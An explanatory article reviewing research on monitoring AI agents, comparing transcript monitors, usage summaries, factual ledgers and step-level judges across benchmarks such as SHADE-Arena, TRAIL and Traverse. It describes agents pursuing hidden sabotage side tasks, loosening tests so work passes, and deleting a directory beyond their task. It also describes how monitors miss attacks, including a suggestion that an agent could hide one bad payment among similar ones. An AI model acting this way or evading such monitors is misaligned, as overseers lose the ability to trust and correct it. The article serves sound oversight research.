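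The agents worked on an isolated computer, mainly through the command line, and had up to 15 steps per task. A program then checked whether the harm had happened, such as whether the firewall was off. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the 52 computer tasks. GPT-5 had the lowest completion rate, at 42%.

The standard monitor was a language model that judged the agent's action at each step. In some tests it also received the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning. A flag at any step marked the whole task as malicious. Tian and colleagues report each monitor's recall, the share of malicious tasks it detected. The table averages the recall rates from the first version of their paper across six agents.

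| Monitor | Common malicious prompts | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Computer tasks, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 79% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 72% | 59% |

The last column excludes tasks that the agent refused before taking any action, so it isn't exactly comparable with the column before it. Even so, the monitors clearly did worse with actions alone. In one task, the user told the agent to copy image files stealthily so that someone could steal them later. A monitor given the instruction and reasoning flagged the run, but a monitor given only the copying commands classified it as harmless.

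An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When an agent had to overheat a processor until the computer shut down, the monitor with access to the agent's reasoning classified this as a legitimate stress test. The monitor that saw only the commands flagged them.

Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's method, in which a model summarized each interaction and combined the summaries into an overall report. They compared it with the standard monitor on runs by a Claude 4 Sonnet agent. The method improved detection with both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor, with a larger improvement for Claude 4 Sonnet.

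### Why the two versions give different figures

The average detection rate rose from 72% in the first version of the paper to 77% in the second, and the reported gain from the summaries rose from at most 4% to as much as 13%. The second version added GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the six original agents, and Claude 4 Sonnet to the three original monitors. Both versions used 52 computer tasks.

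The 72% figure matches the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the three monitors in the table. All three together average 78%, so the rise to 77% could come largely from which monitors the average includes. Claude 4 Sonnet did modestly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The larger gain from summaries is simpler to explain, because it occurred with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor, which the first version didn't include. Today's models might gain more than 13% if stronger models benefit more from the method, but two monitors are too few to establish a trend.

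Neither version makes clear whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. The second version's abstract uses "percentage points" for a different comparison and a plain percentage for this one, which is weak evidence that this gain is relative. The difference is small in practice. If a monitor caught 40 of the 52 tasks (77%) without summaries, a gain of 13 percentage points would be seven more tasks, and a relative gain of 13% would be five. The earlier gain of 4% would be one or two tasks either way.

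Five to seven extra catches would be useful, but they come from a single agent that attempted each task once. Every task was malicious, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The summaries may just have made the monitor more likely to flag any run. The researchers also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on harmless versions of the computer tasks, to see whether it was unable to do the tasks or refusing them. Giving those runs to the monitors would have shown how often they raised false alarms.

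The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of summarizing, because the standard monitor judged the run step by step while the overall report covered all the steps. Some of the gain may come from considering the run as a whole, which a monitor could also do by reading the full transcript in one pass. A run of at most 15 steps would often be short enough for that.

### Patterns across runs and steps within them

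CUAHarm tests whether summaries help a monitor recognise a harmful run, which is not the main purpose of Anthropic's system. Each task is harmful by itself, and the instruction usually makes that obvious. A direct test of the click-farm argument would hide a few coordinated frauds among the traffic of many ordinary users, then count how many the usage summaries revealed. Neither Sumers and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report such a test.

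The argument is still plausible for patterns across runs, and it could apply to agents' faults as well as users' crimes. Suppose the company with the billing software has agents carry out 300 similar migrations, and they loosen a test in 60 of them. If even a third of the summaries for those 60 runs mention the change, a summary of all 300 has 20 examples to draw on. It could reveal a habit that nobody had thought to look for and that a reviewer who saw only one run might have dismissed as a sensible edit.

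Finding the bug at step 287 is a different task. Many of the 60 edits may be justified, as several were in the original migration, and the summary of all 300 runs wouldn't show which edits hide wrong invoice totals. Its citations could lead a reviewer to some of the runs, but they would still have to find the edit in each transcript and check it against the invoices.

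## Short factual records compared with full transcripts

A ledger is a factual record of an agent's actions and their results. A model writes it without giving a verdict and before anyone has decided what to ask about the run. The ledger is meant to keep details that a summary of 300 migrations would leave out. Two papers from Carnegie Mellon University, with four authors in common, examine whether a monitor can work from a ledger instead of the transcript.

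### Harmless runs that look suspicious

The earlier paper, *Paranoid Monitors* by Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), uses an agent that reads a woman's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The task comes from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents also carry out a hidden side task, such as sending $5,000 to an outsider. The researchers added harmless email and file searches to stretch the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens. They then inserted one of four faults:

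- a payment to an address one letter different from the right one
- a payment to Olivia, although a file shows that Jake holds the role the user wanted to pay
- three payments of $3,100 in place of one forbidden transfer of $9,500
- a payment from a category of funds that the user had ruled out

Each bad transcript had a matching harmless version without the fault. A monitor read each transcript in full and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The suspicion gap is the average score of the bad transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones. If both groups average 3.5, the gap is zero, and the scores don't help a reviewer decide which runs to open.

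In transcripts longer than about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless runs at least as high as bad ones. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the scores of bad and harmless runs was close to zero in the longest transcripts. Some monitors also refused the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every split-payment transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

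The proposed fix has two stages. One model reads the full transcript under neutral instructions and extracts the relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. Another model sees only those facts and gives the score. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised the gap in the longest transcripts to more than 1.5 for most of the faults. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder faults.

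The two stages overlap because the first often judges the run as well as extracting facts from it. The researchers wrote different extraction instructions for each fault, and three of the four sets ask for a pass or fail verdict. The second model's scoring guide ties a pass to a score of 1 and a fail to 4 or 5, so it often mainly turned a verdict into a number. The standard monitor received only a general request to look for worrying behaviour and a warning that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious. Part of the improvement must therefore come from telling the monitor what to look for.

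The split payments are a better test because the instructions for that fault call for a list of payments without a verdict. The neutral wording stopped the refusals, but the second model sometimes missed the fault in the list.

Length can also cause the opposite error, making monitors miss dangerous actions. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that frontier models from 2026 missed them 2 to 30 times more often in much longer transcripts. Models also differ a lot. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A company would therefore have to test its monitor on transcripts as long as the ones its agents produce.

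### Writing the record before the question

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) fixes the main weakness of the earlier experiment. Its writer model never sees the rule that the ledger will later help to enforce. The writer reads a transcript once and records what happened in the ledger, with instructions not to judge any of it. Later, a reader model receives only the ledger and one policy, which is a rule in ordinary language about what an agent may do. The reader decides whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

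The alternative is rereading, in which the same reader gets the full transcript for every policy. The writer and the reader were both Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model. The researchers also had the 31-billion-parameter version reread the transcripts.

They compared two kinds of ledger. The narrative ledger is a chronological prose account of every action, with its recipients, amounts and outcomes. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a summary, a list of actions and a list of the user's constraints.

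The 900 transcripts come from three benchmarks, 300 from each. In half of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, the agent had completed a hidden side task. In τ-bench, agents serve the customers of an airline and a shop, and in τ²-bench they serve the customers of a phone company, who can also use tools. The median SHADE-Arena transcript has about 28,000 tokens, while the medians for the other two are below 4,000. The researchers left out SHADE-Arena transcripts of more than 65,536 tokens, so the results don't cover the very long runs that reviewers most need help with.

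There were four types of policy:

- Atomic policies forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase.
- Paraphrased policies state the same rules without naming the agent's tools.
- Compositional policies depend on several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user didn't mention.
- Contrastive pairs are two versions of a policy with a small difference, which often reverses the right answer. For example, one version sets a spending limit one cent below the largest payment and the other sets it one cent above.

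A script worked out the right answers from the tool results, so they don't depend on a model's opinion.

### Accuracy with the ledger and with the transcript

The first three policy types make eight sets, because τ²-bench has no compositional policies. The table gives the average AUC for each set, with the narrative ledger in the first results column.

| Policy set | 12B model, ledger | 12B model, transcript | 31B model, transcript |
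|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrased | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| τ-bench, atomic | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| τ-bench, paraphrased | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| τ-bench, compositional | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| τ²-bench, atomic | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrased | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

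The 12B model did at least as well with the ledger as with the transcript on all eight sets. The difference was statistically significant on four: the compositional policies in SHADE-Arena, both τ-bench sets without compositional policies, and the paraphrased policies in τ²-bench. The 31B model with the transcript scored higher than the 12B model with the ledger on five of the eight sets, so a ledger doesn't generally make up for using a smaller model.

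The most surprising result is that the 12B ledger reader outscored the 31B model on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies, 0.777 to 0.713. Most of the lead comes from one of the four policies, the ban on emailing people the user didn't mention, where the 12B model scored 0.840 and the 31B model scored 0.630. Applying this policy requires comparing every recipient with the user's messages, which may be thousands of tokens away. In yes-or-no verdicts, the 31B model missed 69 of the 93 violations and the 12B model missed 20.

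The 12B model with the full transcript missed only 6 violations, but it reported a violation in 198 of the 207 transcripts that obeyed the policy. It gave 160 of those the lowest suspicion score, so its verdicts and scores often disagreed. With thresholds set to keep the false-positive rate at or below about 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of the violations across the four compositional policies, compared with 45% for the 31B model and 6% for the 12B model with the transcript.

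The models that read transcripts also did worse when the policies used plain wording instead of tool names. On τ²-bench, the 12B model's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.816. With the ledger, its AUC changed by less than 0.02 on every benchmark. This matters because someone who writes a new rule after an incident may not know the names of the agent's tools.

The contrastive pairs test whether the reader's answers depend on the rule itself. When the edit reversed the right answer, the ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% for the 12B model with the transcript and 92% for the 31B model. But when the edit should not have changed the answer, the ledger reader got 74% of pairs right, compared with 86% for the 12B model with the transcript.

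Much of the ledger's advantage seems to come from collecting the facts before judging them. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions before giving its verdict, the difference between it and the ledger reader was no longer significant, excluding checks that hit the output limit. This supports the idea behind the two-stage monitor better than the earlier experiment did. However, the model has to list the actions again for every policy, while a stored ledger can be reused.

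Having less text to read also helps. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave a monitor only the ledger, its AUC on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies was 0.777. Adding the full log of actions after the ledger lowered the AUC to 0.691. Putting the log before the ledger raised it to 0.740, which was still lower than with the ledger alone.

### When a ledger pays for itself

A ledger for a SHADE-Arena transcript takes about 32,000 tokens to produce, 30,000 to read the transcript and almost 2,000 to write the record. Each check then takes about 2,100 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for rereading the transcript. Using a ledger therefore takes slightly more tokens in total for one check, but fewer for two or more.

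| Policies checked, one at a time | Tokens with a ledger | Tokens with rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| 8 | 49,000 | 240,000 |

The savings are smaller for short transcripts. On τ²-bench, the ledger saves tokens only with three or more checks. Output tokens also usually cost more than input tokens, and writing the ledger takes many of them. If one output token costs as much as four input tokens, the saving from checking all five τ²-bench policies drops from 30% to about 7%. At that price ratio, using the ledger to check eight policies on SHADE-Arena still costs less than a quarter as much as using the full transcripts.

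These figures assume that the policies arrive one at a time. If a company knows all its policies in advance, a model can check them together in a single reading. In a test with ten policies on transcripts of agents managing a calendar, a single reading took 51,000 tokens per transcript, compared with 48,000 for the ledger method, with similar accuracy. Prompt caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, would also reduce the computation needed for rereading.

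Ledgers are therefore most useful for questions that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a company stores 10,000 runs as long as those in SHADE-Arena and then learns that one of its agents emailed a stranger. Checking the ledgers for similar cases would take about 21 million tokens, compared with 300 million for the transcripts. But creating the ledgers would already have taken about 320 million, so if the company never asked another question, it would have used more tokens than if it had just checked the transcripts.

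### Which details survive

A ledger can answer a new question only if the writer kept the right details. Nagarajan and colleagues took 611 successful actions in SHADE-Arena that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and counted how often the ledger mentioned that detail together with the action.

| Type of ledger | Detail kept with its action | Detail kept anywhere in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
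| Narrative | 71% | 78% |
| Structured, from a writer with extra training | 57% | 57% |
| Structured, without extra training | 30% | 40% |

Even the best type of record lost the link between action and detail in 29% of cases. Most losses occurred when the writer replaced repeated actions with a count, such as "ten tickets booked". One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount, which is needed to check a spending policy. The phrase "several tests" in the summary of the invented billing run has the same fault. A later rule against loosened tests could catch step 287 only if the ledger had a separate entry for that step, including the change from one cent to one dollar.

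The study also tested a concise factual summary, which is close to a neutral summary. On 100 SHADE-Arena transcripts with atomic policies, the 12B reader's AUC was 0.743 with this summary and 0.882 with a narrative ledger. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the summary was limited to about 1,170 tokens and the ledgers averaged nearly 2,000. But an earlier version of the ledger still scored 0.818 with a limit of 1,600 tokens, which cut off 61 of the 100 records in the middle of an action. The ledger's higher score seems to come from asking for every action and its details, as well as from its length.

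Removing sections from the structured ledgers supports the same conclusion. The AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.685 without the list of actions, but was 0.907 when only the summary section was removed. Readers could apply these policies just as well without the summary.

For some questions, a company may not need a model to write the record. The researchers also wrote a script that lists each tool call with any addresses, amounts and file names it finds. The script's lists beat the narrative ledger on the atomic policies of both customer-service benchmarks, for example by 0.963 to 0.938 on τ-bench. The script had access to some tool calls there that the ledger writer didn't, which probably helped. But it scored 0.496 on τ-bench's compositional policies, no better than guessing. The script also omits the user's messages, so its list can't show whether the user asked for an action.

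### Where the ledger loses the evidence

Short records failed most clearly on 159 transcripts from CUA-SHADE-Arena, a related benchmark in which agents use a computer and some carry out hidden attacks. The 12B model's AUC was 0.896 with the full transcript, 0.770 with a narrative ledger and 0.743 with a structured one. Most of the text in these transcripts consists of file contents and command outputs, which a short record can't reproduce.

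The structured ledger's score rose to 0.855 when it also included the actions that changed something on the computer, with their results. But this increased the amount to read from about 1,500 tokens to 14,900, almost as many as the 16,800 in the average transcript.

Some attacks were missed even though the writer had recorded the evidence. The researchers sampled 20 attacks that the 12B model caught in the transcript but missed in the structured ledger. In eight cases, the ledger lacked the evidence, such as a falsified salary or a command that copied documents to a hidden folder. In six, the ledger contained the evidence, but the reader didn't act on it. One of these ledgers recorded a salary change word for word, and another mentioned a hidden file with an employee's social security number. The other six misses had mixed or unclear causes.

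Coding runs are probably more like these transcripts than like customer-service chats. In the billing run, a ledger might well record the edit to the test, because it is an action. But the evidence that the invoice totals are still wrong is in the output of the failed tests. A writer that doesn't expect questions about rounding has little reason to copy the figures from that output.

Ledgers also did badly on two policies about the content of messages. One forbade sending a person's private information to anyone else, and the other forbade transactions and data sharing that the user hadn't requested. The 12B reader averaged 0.559 with the narrative ledger, close to guessing, and 0.685 with the transcript. It gave the lowest suspicion score to 36 of the 43 violations of the privacy policy. A ledger entry may record an email to a colleague but omit the home address in it. Two Claude models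 decided the right answers for these policies, and a researcher settled their disagreements.

Omitting who took an action can also cause false alarms. In τ²-bench, customers can turn on international roaming themselves, but one policy forbids the agent to do it. In 14 transcripts where the agent had obeyed this policy, the narrative ledger recorded that the roaming setting was used but not that the customer had used it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these and none of the other 247 transcripts without a violation.

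Any gap in the short record affects every later check, because the reader has no other source. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original transcripts and having a person review them before any serious decision.

### Finding a hidden side task

Most of these policies name an action to look for. Sabotage is harder to find because the agent may use permitted actions for a hidden purpose. The researchers tested sabotage detection separately, using structured ledgers and a fixed description of the kinds of attack to look for. The table shows the AUC for each reader.

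| Transcripts | 31B model, transcript | 12B model, transcript | 12B model, ledger from a writer with extra training | 12B model, ledger from an untrained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar tasks | 0.904 | 0.651 | 0.779 | 0.712 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.751 | 0.680 | 0.662 | 0.560 |
| Computer use | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.777 | 0.759 |

Of these options, the 31B model with the full transcript did best on all three sets of tasks. Ledgers helped the 12B model on the calendar tasks but not on the other two. On SHADE-Arena, a reader given the untrained writer's ledgers did only slightly better than chance at spotting a completed side task, although readers of the same kind of ledger could usually tell whether the agent had bought something or deleted a file. A company worried about sabotage would therefore do better to use its tokens on a stronger model that reads the full transcript.

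Even 0.751 is modest, and flags would be much less precise in a company where sabotage is rarer than in this test.

Scoring the transcript and the ledger separately, then averaging the scores, was more promising than giving both to one reader. Averaging the 12B model's score from the transcript with its score from the trained writer's ledger gave 0.730 on SHADE-Arena, up from 0.680 with the transcript alone. Averaging also helped on the calendar tasks, reaching 0.779, but made little difference on computer use. It costs more than rereading the transcript because the company pays for the ledger and for both checks.

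A saboteur might also try to influence the record. Nagarajan and colleagues inserted one of four short messages at the moment of the attack in 48 calendar transcripts. One was a claim that the user had approved the action, and another was an instruction to the monitor not to flag it. None of the messages significantly changed detection by any of the monitors, including those that read ledgers. But the messages were fixed, and the researchers didn't test agents that actively try to make the writer leave something out of the ledger. An agent that knows how ledgers lose details could hide one bad payment among many similar ones.

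### Carrying weak evidence forward

Sometimes no single action looks suspicious. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), reading an internal document is harmless, and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email can leak them. A monitor needs information about the first action when it evaluates the second.

Several methods try to carry such evidence through a long run. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Kale and colleagues found that combining layered summaries with reading in sequence helps weaker models monitor stronger agents. Anthropic's system for computer use also uses layered summaries. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike and colleagues (2026) have one model select suspicious excerpts for a second model to score.

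In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a model to update a short memory of safety-relevant facts at each turn. A judge reads this memory instead of the full history before approving the agent's next action. Unlike a neutral ledger, the memory is kept for detecting threats, but the model still has to select what to keep before it is clear how the run will end.

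Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that a running memory can overwrite early hints for this reason. In their method, a model called the Compressor reads the entire transcript after the run ends and condenses it into 16 vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector can draw on any part of the run, so a weak sign near the beginning can be combined with its consequence near the end. A second model, the Reader, then uses the full transcript and the vectors to estimate the probability that the run was unsafe. Training needs only a safe or unsafe label for each run, so nobody has to mark the bad steps.

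The method had the highest accuracy on three safety benchmarks with each of four small models. It beat ordinary training of the same models by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points, with the smallest gains on the benchmark with the shortest transcripts. On a separate test with increasingly long inputs, its safety rate fell from 79% to 76%, while the rate for a method with a running memory fell from 78% to 55%.

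Unlike a reader with only a ledger, the Reader still has the transcript, so it can recover details that the vectors lose. But the method therefore saves no reading, and a person can't check the 16 vectors as they could a ledger. Hong and colleagues found signs that the vectors direct the Reader's attention towards the risky parts of a run, but its output is a single probability, so a reviewer who learns that a 400-step run is probably unsafe still has to find out which step made it so.

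## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A language model, which researchers call a judge, can save the reviewer that search by naming the faulty step instead of scoring the whole run. With a reliable judge, a reviewer could open one passage of a 400-step transcript and see the problem there. Several benchmarks have tested how well judges find the faulty step since 2025, mostly using agents' honest mistakes. The results depend heavily on what counts as the faulty step.

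### TRAIL and its three scores

TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues released in May 2025, contains 148 agent transcripts in which human annotators marked 841 errors. In about four-fifths of the transcripts, agents research questions on the web. In the rest, an agent tries to fix a software bug. Each transcript is a series of logged operations, such as a call to a model or to a tool. For each error, the annotators recorded the operation where it occurred, its type (from a list of more than 20) and how much it mattered.

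Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, define the three scores that a judge receives:

- Location accuracy is the share of the operations reported by the judge that the annotators had also marked.
- Category F1 combines precision and recall for each type of error, wherever in the run the errors are.
- Joint accuracy is the share of reported errors with both the right operation and the right type.

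Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge at launch, with a joint accuracy of 18% on the research runs and 5% on the software runs, or 11% overall. Its location accuracy was 55% on the research runs and 24% on the software runs. The software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process. These models are well out of date, but their scores remain the usual baseline.

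Location accuracy is like precision in that it doesn't penalize a judge for missing errors. A judge could score 100% by reporting only the most obvious error in each run, even though the average run has almost six. A judge that reported every operation would score about 39% on the research runs and 19% on the software runs, because annotators marked those shares of the operations as errors. Gemini's scores of 55% and 24% are only about 16 and 5 points higher.

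TRAIL also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only four of its 148 transcripts contain no errors. Many of the errors are minor. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total, and the researchers provoked some of these in the software runs by adding rules such as a limit on output length.

### Narrow judges find more errors

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, replaced the single judge with six, each checking a different thing, such as whether the agent followed its plan or used its tools correctly. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snowflake, wrote the judges' instructions using half of TRAIL's research runs and tested the judges on the other half, which has 59 transcripts and 281 errors.

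Together, the six judges noticed 95% of the errors and named the right operation for 86%. A single judge with a description of the agent noticed 55% and located 49%. The difference was largest for low-impact errors, where the six noticed 81% and the single judge no more than 30%.

Six attempts find more errors than one, and the paper doesn't report precision for the six together. The team also decided by hand whether each judge had found an error. When a model did this checking, the share of errors counted as noticed by the tool-use judge fell from 97% to 79%. Lenient marking can't easily explain such a large advantage over a single judge, but the 95% figure may be too high.

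Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks and tested its product, had a judge model examine each operation separately and added some checks on the whole run. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, location accuracy was 82% on the research runs and 86% on the software runs. When the same model read each log in one pass, its accuracy was 29% and 7%, even after the researchers excluded the logs that were too long for it.

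They conclude that the method matters more than the model. That may well be right, but 29% and 7% are lower than the scores for reporting every operation, so something besides poor judgment is probably involved. Copying errors may be one cause. A judge that reads the entire log has to give the faulty operation's 16-character code, and a miscopied code counts as a wrong location. A judge that sees one operation at a time can't make that mistake. We also can't tell from the 82% and 86% how many errors the product failed to locate.

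Reading operations one at a time also misses some errors. In one run, an agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and made them up. Checks on single operations caught the made-up measurements and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the poor search and the repeated failed attempts. Checks on the whole run caught all of these except the badly formatted tool call.

### Many flags or few

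The table shows how often two of Jia and colleagues' judges named the right operation in the 59 test transcripts. Their results illustrate the choice a reviewer faces. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Relevant errors | Located | Not located | Other flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent follow its plan? | 65 | 56 | 9 | 33 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
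| Did it use its tools correctly? | 128 | 52 | 76 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

The plan judge suits a person who is debugging an agent and can check every flag. If each of the 33 surplus flags takes five minutes to dismiss, the person spends less than three hours on them across 59 transcripts and has only nine errors left to locate. The tool judge suits automatic uses where nobody checks the flags, such as removing bad runs from training data. Its flags are usually right, but a person who relied on them to find tool errors would miss more than half.

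The tool judge's low recall is less serious than it looks, because it detected 124 of the 128 errors but often attributed them to the wrong operation. Inconsistent labels in TRAIL may be partly responsible. Madvil and colleagues describe a run in which the agent repeatedly gave malformed input to a page-scrolling tool. The annotators marked the tool's operation in two steps and the model's operation in the next two, although the fault was the same. A judge that always attributed the fault to the model would be marked wrong on two of the four steps. The two operations are next to each other, so a reviewer who opened either would see the problem.

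A bigger problem is that the precision figures may leave out flags on harmless operations. The published precision, recall and accuracy fit together exactly if the researchers scored each judge only on the 281 known errors. In that case, the plan judge's 33 surplus flags marked real errors that belonged to another judge. Jia and colleagues instead say the precision figures are too low, because the judges also flagged real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed. The choice between many flags and few is real, but these numbers probably don't show how much time a reviewer would lose to false alarms.

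### Three meanings of "the wrong step"

Two careful people could name different steps as the one where a run went wrong, as an honest version of the invented billing run shows. In this version, the agent converts some dates wrongly at step 40 and fixes them when a test fails. At step 95, it misreads the manual and writes code that rounds invoice amounts wrongly. The invoice test first fails at step 260, and the agent loosens the test at step 287.

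| Meaning | Step in the billing run | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake: the earliest wrong decision | 40, the dates | Traverse |
| Decisive mistake: the one whose correction would have saved the run | 95, the rounding code | CatchBench |
| Where the damage appears | 260, the first failed invoice test | Some of TRAIL's labels |

Step 287 isn't in the table, although a reviewer most needs to see that step. It is arguably the decisive mistake, since an agent that left the test alone would have had to keep looking for the bug. TRAIL would probably include it either way, because its annotators marked every error they found. A judge that named step 287 would get no credit for finding the first mistake, but it would lead the reviewer straight to the problem.

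The different meanings matter most when an agent does lasting harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the agent finished its task and the run counted as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in their transcripts, and 54% were on steps that human labelers had marked as correct. A judge trained to find the first mistake in the task could therefore miss the step that did the most damage.

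### How well judges find the first mistake

The same paper, published in September 2026 by researchers at UCLA, New York University and Google, introduced a benchmark called Traverse. It has 600 transcripts of agents fixing software, of which 306 contain a mistake; 721 of agents working in a terminal, of which 541 do; and 102 of agents analysing biological data, of which 38 do.

A decision counts as a mistake only if it changes something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads the task away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on the step was fairly high (kappa 0.73). For the science runs, they could also see a language model's suggestions, which may have drawn their answers closer to those of the judges.

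The researchers then gave six models the full transcripts and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table shows how often each model correctly identified that step in runs that contained a mistake.

| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal, exact step | Terminal, within 3 steps | Science, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 30% | 53% | 58% |
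| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 32% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 25% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 32% | 23% | 40% | 53% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. The best judges came within three steps about half the time, which is more encouraging for a reviewer who reads a few steps on either side of a flag.

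The near misses may occur partly because mistakes cluster. In software runs, a step is wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. The most visible errors also tend to come late. Faulty actions, such as commands that the computer rejects, make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes. When a judge notices a rejected command, the original mistake may therefore be a bad assumption several steps earlier. A language model sorted the mistakes into these types, and two such models agreed only moderately.

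The researchers argue that longer runs make the first mistake harder to find. The best score is 63% on science runs, where transcripts with a mistake average 12 steps, and 27% on software runs, where they average 28. But the terminal transcripts average 35 steps, and all six judges did better on those than on software, so the type of task matters too. The researchers say that accuracy also falls with length within each type, but the paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. On TRAIL, judges' accuracy at locating errors did fall as the logs got longer, with a correlation of −0.38.

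Like the placeholder, a mismatch in the transcript counts suggests that the paper is unfinished. Traverse has 600 software transcripts, but the researchers say they selected it from a larger collection, which has only 565. The main result probably doesn't depend on this, since every judge did poorly, but the exact percentages may change.

### What a single flag is worth

Those percentages leave out runs without a mistake, but a reviewer would receive flags for some of those too. Based on its precision and recall, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged a step in about 358 of the 600 software runs. Of those 358, 142 had no mistake, and in 82 it named the first mistake exactly. So 23% of its flags were on the right step, and about 39% were within three steps of it. GPT-5.5 flagged more of the runs with mistakes, but only about 16% of its flags were exactly right.

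About half of these software runs contained a mistake. If only one in ten did and Gemini behaved the same way, it would flag about 505 of every 1,000 runs and name the right step in 27 of them, or about one in 19.

The paper presents detecting whether a run contains any mistake as much easier than locating it, citing F1 scores of up to 70% for software runs and 88% for terminal runs. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, and a judge with no skill can score high if most runs are bad. Flagging every run would score 68% on software, better than five of the six judges, and 86% on terminal runs, where the judges scored between 82% and 88%. The judges clearly beat this baseline only on the science runs, scoring 66% to 80% compared with 54%.

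The judges fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the software runs with a mistake, but it also flagged more than half of the mistake-free runs. Claude Opus 4.6 gave far fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the runs with a mistake. A company that used Claude here would see few flags and might wrongly conclude that few runs had mistakes.

In about 43% of the failed runs in the researchers' larger collection, annotators found no single mistake that caused the failure, because it built up through several weak decisions. A summary might describe this kind of failure better than a flag would, but none of these studies tested that. If some of Traverse's mistake-free runs failed gradually, some of the judges' apparent false alarms were reasonable.

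### Choosing a run is different from repairing one

The researchers also trained a small model called Scout on 1,904 annotated transcripts to label every step as correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the large models in the table. The researchers report that it finds the first mistake more accurately than those models, including in science runs, which were not in its training data.

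They then used Scout to improve agents' results. One or more agents attempted each task more than once, and Scout picked the attempt it rated most likely to be correct. The success rate on 89 terminal tasks was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 software tasks, the figures were 78.0% and 75.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% on the software tasks on its own, which reduces the gain there to 1.2 percentage points.

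Scout scored each finished run, and no agent went back to a faulty step and tried again, so this doesn't test whether locating an error helps to fix it. A model could be good at picking the best of five runs without knowing where the other four went wrong.

Other results in the paper give some reason for doubt. Software agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they noticed their first mistake. Terminal agents solved it 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. A message that names the exact step might help more than a vague sense that something is wrong, particularly if it arrives before the agent has built on the mistake. Testing this would mean returning some agents to the flagged step and others to a random step for comparison.

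### When a failure becomes visible

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested how early in a run a failure can be predicted. It gave statistical models the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each run. The models used features such as the number of steps and which steps depended on earlier ones, and didn't read the text.

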